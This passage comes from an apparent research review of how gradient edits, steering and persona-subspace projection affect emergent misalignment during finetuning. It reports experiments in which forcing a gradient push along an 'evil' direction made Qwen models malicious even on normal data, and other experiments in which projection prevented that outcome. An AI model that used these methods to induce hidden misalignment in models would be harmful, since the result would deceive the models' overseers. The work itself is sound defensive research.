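- **Remove:** replace c with 0.

They added nothing to the forward pass. Each run went through the data once, in 147 optimiser steps, instead of the usual three times. The table shows the "evil" scores afterwards:

| Training data | Edited direction | No edit | Attenuate | Amplify | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | "Evil" vector | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
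| Evil | Random vector | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 90.2 |
| Normal | "Evil" vector | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |

The model became just as malicious without the component, so the component is not necessary for learning the trait. But consistently pushing the model along v was enough to produce the trait, even on normal data, and consistently pushing it against v prevented the trait. Grant and colleagues conclude that the component's direction is causally relevant to learning the trait.

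Amplifying also lowered the model's coherence score from 89.4 to 31.0 on the "evil" data, and the score ended at 47.5 on normal data. The score of 97.7 therefore comes from a model that often wrote badly. Attenuating left coherence at 81.8, so a general breakdown can't explain the score of 0.5. It would still be useful to repeat the run with the malicious answers in capital letters, to see whether the model can learn a harmless habit while the edit is in place.

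The random vector is a lenient control here, as it was for the cosines, because |c| is probably smaller along it, which would make the edit weaker. Consistent with this, coherence hardly changed when Grant and colleagues forced the sign along the random vector. Forcing the sign along the persona vector of an unrelated trait would be a stricter test.

### A forced push is stronger than a natural one

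In ordinary training, some tokens push toward the feature and others push away, and these pushes mostly cancel. Suppose the tokens' cosines with v average 0.0122, as in the "evil" data, and have a standard deviation of 0.05. If they follow a normal distribution, their average absolute value is about 0.041. Amplifying would then more than triple the average push, and attenuating would make it as large as amplifying does, but in the opposite direction.

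This also explains how normal data can make a model malicious. The natural pushes on normal data may cancel almost completely, but amplifying reverses the negative ones, so the pushes add up to a large total. The experiment shows that a strong artificial push can make a model malicious, but not that a push of the size found in real data would be enough.

*Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) suggests that a gradient toward a misalignment direction is often not enough to make a model misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt measured dL/dε, the rate at which the training loss of Qwen2.5-32B changes as one adds a misalignment direction to the activations. Before finetuning, the slope was −0.52 for insecure code, −0.37 for secure code and about zero for a random direction. Secure code therefore pushed toward the misalignment direction about 70% as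 strongly as insecure code did. Yet LoRA finetuning on insecure code made 4.75% of answers misaligned, while finetuning on secure code made none misaligned.

Forcing the sign also keeps the push from weakening as the model fits the data, so nothing limits how far training moves the model. With preventative steering at ε = 2, the average projection on the "evil" vector moved from −22.8 to −30.2 and stayed there. When Grant and colleagues forced an attenuating component for three passes, the projection went to −859.8. The training loss fell to 2.03 and then rose to 7.61. The finished model could no longer write, so it scored 0 for both coherence and "evil".

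Preventative steering with a very large vector (strengths of 100 to 1,000) caused a similar collapse. The projection ended between −556 and −982, and coherence was again 0. Grant and colleagues therefore treat the one-pass edits as evidence only of the effect's direction.

### Why removing the component changes so little

The first-order formula for one training step suggests an explanation. Split each token's negative activation gradient into its component along v and a remainder rₛ that is orthogonal to v:

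−gₛ = cₛv + rₛ

The movement of token t along v is then

v·Δhₜ ≈ η Σₛ cₛ(vᵀJₜJₛᵀv) + η Σₛ vᵀJₜJₛᵀrₛ

Removing the component along v sets the first sum to zero and leaves the second. The remainder contains nearly all the gradient. Even for a token whose gradient has a cosine of 0.05 with v, the component makes up only 0.25% of the squared length. If the products JₜJₛᵀ turn a small part of the remainder toward v, the activations still move along v. In the earlier example with two matrices, removing the component would double the movement along v, from 0.25η to 0.5η.

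Forcing the sign changes the first sum. The term for the token's own gradient always moves the activation in the intended direction, because its factor vᵀJₜJₜᵀv equals ‖Jₜᵀv‖², which can't be negative. Since all the cₛ now have the same sign, the terms for different tokens are also more likely to add up than to cancel. Once the first sum is large enough, it outweighs the second.

The edit does block one route. Some matrices write to the residual stream at the end of a layer, and their weight gradients are sums of gₛxₛᵀ. If no gₛ has a component along v, plain gradient descent can't change the weights of such a matrix to make it write more along v. But training can still change its inputs by changing earlier matrices, and its existing weights may turn those inputs into output along v.

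Adam may partly restore movement along a direction v even after the gradient's component along v has been removed. Suppose v points along (1, 1, 1) and the descent direction is (2, −1, −1), which is orthogonal to v. Adam's first step uses only the signs, (1, −1, −1), which have a negative component along v, so the step moves away from v. If the descent direction were (−2, 1, 1), the step would move toward v.

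This account is an inference from the formula, and Grant and colleagues don't test it directly. The model may instead learn malice through directions other than v. Runjin Chen and colleagues found something similar when they penalised changes in the projection on a trait's vector during finetuning. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the penalty failed because the model came to represent the trait along other directions.

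Measuring the finetuning shift along v in the model trained without the component could distinguish the two explanations. If the shift is as large as in an unedited run, the remainder moved the activations along v. If it is near zero, the model learned the trait some other way.

### The same edits with a defence in place

Grant and colleagues repeated the edits on the "evil" data while also using preventative steering or inoculation prompts:

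| Defence | No edit | Attenuate | Amplify | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Preventative steering, ε = 2 | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Inoculation, three prompts | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |

Under steering, the gradient's natural component along v is attenuating, so removing it should weaken the defence. Removing it raised the score by about 20 points, to 43.2. Edits along a random direction gave scores between 20.8 and 31.0, so the rise is larger than that scatter. But 43.2 is still less than half of 89.6, the score without a defence when the component is also zero. Around 70% of the protection therefore doesn't depend on the component along v, which agrees with the finding that most of steering's effect on the gradient lies outside v.

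Inoculation prompts bring the average component close to zero, but they must protect the model by changing the rest of the gradient, because removing the component alone did not protect it. With the component removed, the undefended model scored 89.6 and the inoculated one 1.1 (last column).

Amplifying overrode both defences on the "evil" data, though coherence fell to 64.3 with steering and 44.1 with inoculation prompts. On normal data, the highest "evil" score among reasonably coherent checkpoints was 98.4 with no defence, 73.6 with inoculation prompts and only 1.0 with steering. It is unclear why steering blocks the effect of amplifying on normal data but not on the "evil" data.

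### Removing a persona subspace from the activations

Mohammed Nadaf edited activations using a small group of directions instead of a single vector. He extracted the directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before finetuning it on any bad data, using the same comparison between a reckless and a careful speaker as in his measurement of overlap between domains. The model first answered each question under a neutral system prompt, then processed that answer after each of the two speaker prompts. Nadaf averaged the activations over the answer's tokens, subtracted the careful average from the reckless one, and kept up to four main directions of these differences at each of layers 18, 24 and 30.

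The answer tokens are identical, so these directions, unlike a persona vector, can't reflect differences in the answers' wording. But the system prompts still differ in content and length, and the directions show only how the model represents a described speaker, not whether they affect the model's behaviour.

To answer it, Nadaf finetuned the model on risky financial advice and projected the subspace out of the residual stream on every forward pass:

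h ← h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are orthogonal directions of length 1 that span the subspace. He removed the projection before testing the model. The table also includes his edits to the weight gradient. For those edits, he trained only the matrices that write to the residual stream, so they have a separate baseline.

| Edit during finetuning | Broadly misaligned answers | Bad answers on financial questions |
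|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Persona subspace removed from activations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed from activations | 27.5% | 89.4% |
| None, writing matrices only | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| Persona subspace removed from weight gradient | 26.6% | 81.9% |
| Only the persona part of the weight gradient kept | 11.5% | 50.7% |

The zero in the second row is based on 2,100 answers from three training runs, and these answers were also more coherent than the unedited model's. Projection also lowered the rate from 25.9% to zero for advice about extreme sports, and from 25.3% to 0.02% over a second pass through the financial data.

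The subspace overlaps considerably with the direction for the model's ordinary assistant character (average cosine 0.565), so projecting it out might have disrupted the assistant in general. Nadaf removed the overlapping part from the subspace and repeated the run, and the rate was still zero.

The random subspace has as many directions as the persona subspace but carries much less of an activation's squared length. On average, four random directions out of 5,120 carry less than 0.1% of it. A fairer control would remove an unrelated subspace that carries as much as the persona subspace does. Nadaf acknowledges that he didn't run one, and that all three control runs used the same random subspace.

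#### The narrow behaviour disappears too

Nadaf had required in advance that the rate of bad financial advice stay within five points of the unedited model's. With the edit, the rate fell from 90.2% to zero. The edit is therefore no use to a developer who wants to teach a narrow skill without side effects, because it also stops the model from learning the skill.

The fall isn't independent evidence, though, because the judge scored both columns on the same alignment scale, with different thresholds. Anything that makes all answers look better aligned will lower both rates. Reckless financial advice may also be part of the same disposition as broad misalignment, in which case no edit could remove one and keep the other. Or the edit may have stopped the model from learning to play any bad character. Nadaf didn't test this last possibility.

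It also matters that he tested the model without the projection, because the model may have learned during training to give bad advice when the subspace was missing, and restoring the subspace may have hidden this. Something similar happens with inoculation prompts when the learned behaviour depends on the prompt. Testing the finished model with the projection in place would show whether this happened.

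Setting an activation's component to zero isn't a neutral edit either. If an ordinary assistant's activations lie on the careful side of zero, zeroing the component moves them toward the reckless side, much as preventative steering does. Training would then need to change the weights less, and the careful component would return afterward. One could test this conjecture by replacing the component with the original model's average value instead of zero.

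### Adding the subspace to an untouched model

Nadaf also ran the reverse experiment. Without finetuning the original model, he added the main persona direction to its activations at the same three layers while it answered questions. He measured the amount added as a fraction of the typical activation length at each layer.

| Dose | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% |
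| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% |

At a dose of 0.30, the original model gave misaligned answers more often than the finetuned one. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers at any dose up to 0.30. The rate of misaligned answers fell at 0.50 because fewer answers were coherent, and only coherent answers can count as misaligned.

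Drake and Eberstadt found a much smaller effect when they took a direction from one finetuned model and added it to another model that shared only its pretraining. On average, 2.83% of the answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

Nadaf calls the subspace necessary and sufficient for broad misalignment, but he tested necessity during training and sufficiency on a finished model. He used projection to test how the subspace affects what the model learns, and injection to test how activations affect its behaviour. Testing whether the subspace is sufficient for learning misalignment would require creating misalignment through training, as Grant and colleagues did by amplifying the component on normal data.

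A test of whether the subspace is necessary in a model that is already misaligned gave a weaker result. When Nadaf projected the subspace out during generation, the misalignment rate fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, while projecting out a random subspace left it at 28.2%. Either the trained model also expresses misalignment through other directions, or removing the subspace at three layers is too weak an edit after training.

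### Activations and weight gradients

Removing the subspace from the weight gradient had no effect on misalignment, and removing the component from the activation gradient had no effect on malice. The two results come from different models and data, so it is less likely that either is a fluke. They also fit the explanation from the first-order formula that training can affect the feature by changing other things.

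Projecting out the activations blocks those other routes. If any weight change produces a component along the subspace, the projection deletes it before it reaches the later layers, so that component can't lower the loss. The projection also removes the gradient component along the subspace during the backward pass. Grant and colleagues' "remove" edit is therefore like the backward half of Nadaf's projection without the forward half. Since the backward half alone had no effect, the forward half probably accounts for most of the projection's effect. But nobody has compared the two methods on the same model with the same directions, and Nadaf removed up to four directions per layer, while Grant and colleagues removed one.

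Finetuning with only the persona part of the weight gradient limited updates to at most 12 directions in a 5,120-dimensional space, but still produced 11.5% misaligned answers. This part of the gradient is evidently enough to produce some misalignment, though the model can also learn misalignment without it. Repeating the test with 12 random directions would show how much misalignment comes from training on any similarly restricted gradient.

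Nadaf also identified the main directions along which finetuning had changed the weights of three misaligned models, and stopped a new finetuning run from changing the weights along them. This constraint lowered the log-probability margin for misaligned answers by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for random directions. The effect is small and only borderline significant when each group of related prompts counts once (p = 0.052). The constraint also made the model much worse at portraying a bad character on request.

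Editing the finished weights had even less effect. Nadaf removed the persona subspace from a misaligned model's writing matrices, then injected the persona direction at increasing doses. Misalignment returned at the same dose as in the unedited model. When he extracted the subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay within the directions he had removed.

### Projection during training and steering away

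Casademunt, Juang and colleagues had already introduced concept ablation finetuning in 2025, which projects unwanted directions out of the activations during training only. The method finds candidate directions with principal components or a sparse autoencoder, and a person decides which ones represent unwanted concepts. According to Drake and Eberstadt, it reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

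Nadaf recounts that ablating the leading principal components without human selection removed the misalignment but also destroyed the intended task. Casademunt and colleagues' method also needs a model that has already become misaligned, because the directions come from comparing it with the original. Persona vectors and Nadaf's subspace don't have this requirement. Casademunt and colleagues found that adding 100 harmless examples to the training data worked as well, so their method is mainly useful when a developer can't change the data.

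Drake and Eberstadt projected out a single misalignment direction while training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they projected out a random direction. The model kept much of the narrow behaviour, with 8.0% of its coherent code insecure, against 10.4% in the random control. Without any projection, 27.8% was insecure, so if these figures are comparable, even a random projection interferes with the narrow task. Each condition had only one training run, but insecure code seems easier to separate from general malice than reckless advice is.

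Subtracting a fixed multiple of the direction during training had the opposite effect. The rise from 24% to 51% mentioned earlier came from a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model, with all its weights trained on bad medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt now report three runs, in which subtracting the direction raised the average rate from 24.2% to 49.7%, with an increase of at least 23 points in each run. With random directions, the rate was between 15.5% and 19.4%.

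The one-number model of preventative steering shows why the two operations differ. Steering with ε = −1 makes the weights learn to supply 2 units of the trait instead of 1, and they still supply 2 once the steering stops. Projection sets the total to zero whatever the weights supply, so changing the weights doesn't affect the loss and training doesn't make them supply more.

Drake and Eberstadt argue instead that removing the direction works for covert data such as insecure code, where the model uses the persona as a shortcut, and can backfire for openly harmful data such as bad medical advice. But Nadaf's projection worked on financial and sports advice, which is openly harmful too. The kind of edit therefore seems to matter more than the kind of data, although the experiments also differ in model size and in whether they used LoRA. Running both edits on the same model with the same medical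 advice would test this.

Adding a direction to the forward pass creates a gradient against it, which is how preventative steering protects a model. Drake and Eberstadt's experiment with steering *toward* the persona therefore also needs a different reading. They added the direction while training on code and found no more broad misalignment than with a random direction, which they take as evidence that pushing a model along the direction can't install the trait. Testing whether a push toward the feature can install a trait requires editing the gradient instead. When Grant and colleagues did so on normal data, the model became malicious.
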